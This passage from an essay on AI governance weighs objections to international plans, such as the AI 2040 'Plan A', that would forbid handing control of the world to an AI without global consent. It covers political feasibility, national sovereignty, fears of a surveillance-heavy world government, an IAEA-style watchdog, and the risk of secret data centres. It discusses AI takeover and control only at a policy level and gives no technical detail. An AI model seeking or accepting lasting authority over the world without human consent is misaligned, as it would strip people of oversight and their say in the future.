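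The most obvious objection is that none of this will happen. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the US and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still not reach a deal. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American research and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. Much of the equipment for checking compliance also doesn't exist yet. Plan A's own estimates are a 3 to 15 percent chance that the plan happens and about a 48 percent chance that the agreement, once made, would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

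Mowshowitz replies that political deals often look impossible until a crisis changes what people will accept, as Covid did with lockdowns and vast cash payments. Gardiner, in *Motivating (or Baby-Stepping Toward) a Global Constitutional Convention for Future Generation*, asks for even-handedness, because the alternatives are also called naive. Both points are fair, but they show only that a deal is possible. Friedman's own suggestion seems more practical. He would start with narrow obligations and limited inspections, and let countries withdraw after a notice period.

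People have already run assemblies and online dialogues, so both are feasible, though partly because governments can ignore them. If collecting everyone's consent is too difficult, that doesn't mean everyone has consented. Anyone able to put an AI in charge of the world should also be able to organise a vote, or at least explain why they can't.

### Sovereignty and the fear of a world government

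States may refuse to let outsiders decide what they do with AI. At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation promoted "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Friedman also complains that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places to put other countries' data centres. Gardiner answers that the supremacy of nation-states isn't guaranteed, and that their failure to deal with problems like climate change has already put it in doubt.

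A government that cares about sovereignty won't find that very comforting, but it has a better reason to want a common procedure. Another country's handover to AI could end its sovereignty altogether. Canada, for example, would lose far more sovereignty to an American AI with lasting authority over the world than to an agreement that nobody may create such an AI without Canada's consent.

A global authority strong enough to prevent a handover might itself become a tyranny. Immanuel Kant, who thought everyone had a duty to join a state, feared that a single world state would become a "soulless despotism". The critic of AI 2040 objected that its plan would let governments watch nearly everything people did with AI. The plan would guarantee full privacy to at most 100,000 chips' worth of computing, about a millionth of the total, while up to 100 billion chips' worth would have no such protection.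 The author who replied thought that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, and that the plan could work with much more privacy.

Having no agreement is also risky. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that one country might dominate all the others after building very advanced AI. Like Ball, it warns that even a democracy could then become autocratic. It favours treaties or a project that several countries run together.

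Gardiner answers worries about overreach by recommending checks and balances, and by noting that living people can overturn institutions that threaten them. This answer works better for a human institution than for an AI ruler. Giving the global body very few tasks would also help. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in most countries without governing any of them. A similar agency could look for attempts at a handover and raise the alarm, but have no power to approve one or to make other laws. It would still need access to many data centres, so privacy would remain a problem.

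### What to do in the meantime

Companies may be able to carry out a handover before any of these procedures exists. People keep their say in the future until they have some way to give it up, so the default should be not to proceed, as the signatories of the 2025 statement also assume. Similarly, a surgeon who has no way of asking a conscious patient for permission may not simply operate.

One objection is that nobody voted for the present arrangement either, and it leaves power with some terrible governments. That is a reason to improve those governments, but declining to hand the future to AI gives them no new authority.

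Alexander's worry about waiting is more serious. He notes that arms-control agreements tend to break down, that chips get better every year, and that a country with a few hidden data centres could eventually build a dangerous AI in secret. If the choice is between a careful handover in 2040 and an accidental one in 2045, refraining could be the worse option. As with the beekeeper's refusal, that would justify overriding the default only if no temporary measure would work. The risk is also a reason to start building a procedure now, while waiting is still possible. Gardiner argues in *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future* that people delegate responsibility for shared problems to institutions. If those institutions can't handle this problem, the people who rely on them have some responsibility for creating better ones.

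People can still delegate to AI without handing the future to it, and governments can regulate dangerous development on their own territory through ordinary law, as they do with nuclear power. Sanders and Casar call their ban permanent, but a later Congress could repeal it.

Plan A would need only a small change to respect this default. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, explain that the plan's pause in the 2030s could continue indefinitely if researchers hadn't solved alignment. The change would be to let the pause also continue for as long as people hadn't agreed to what came next.
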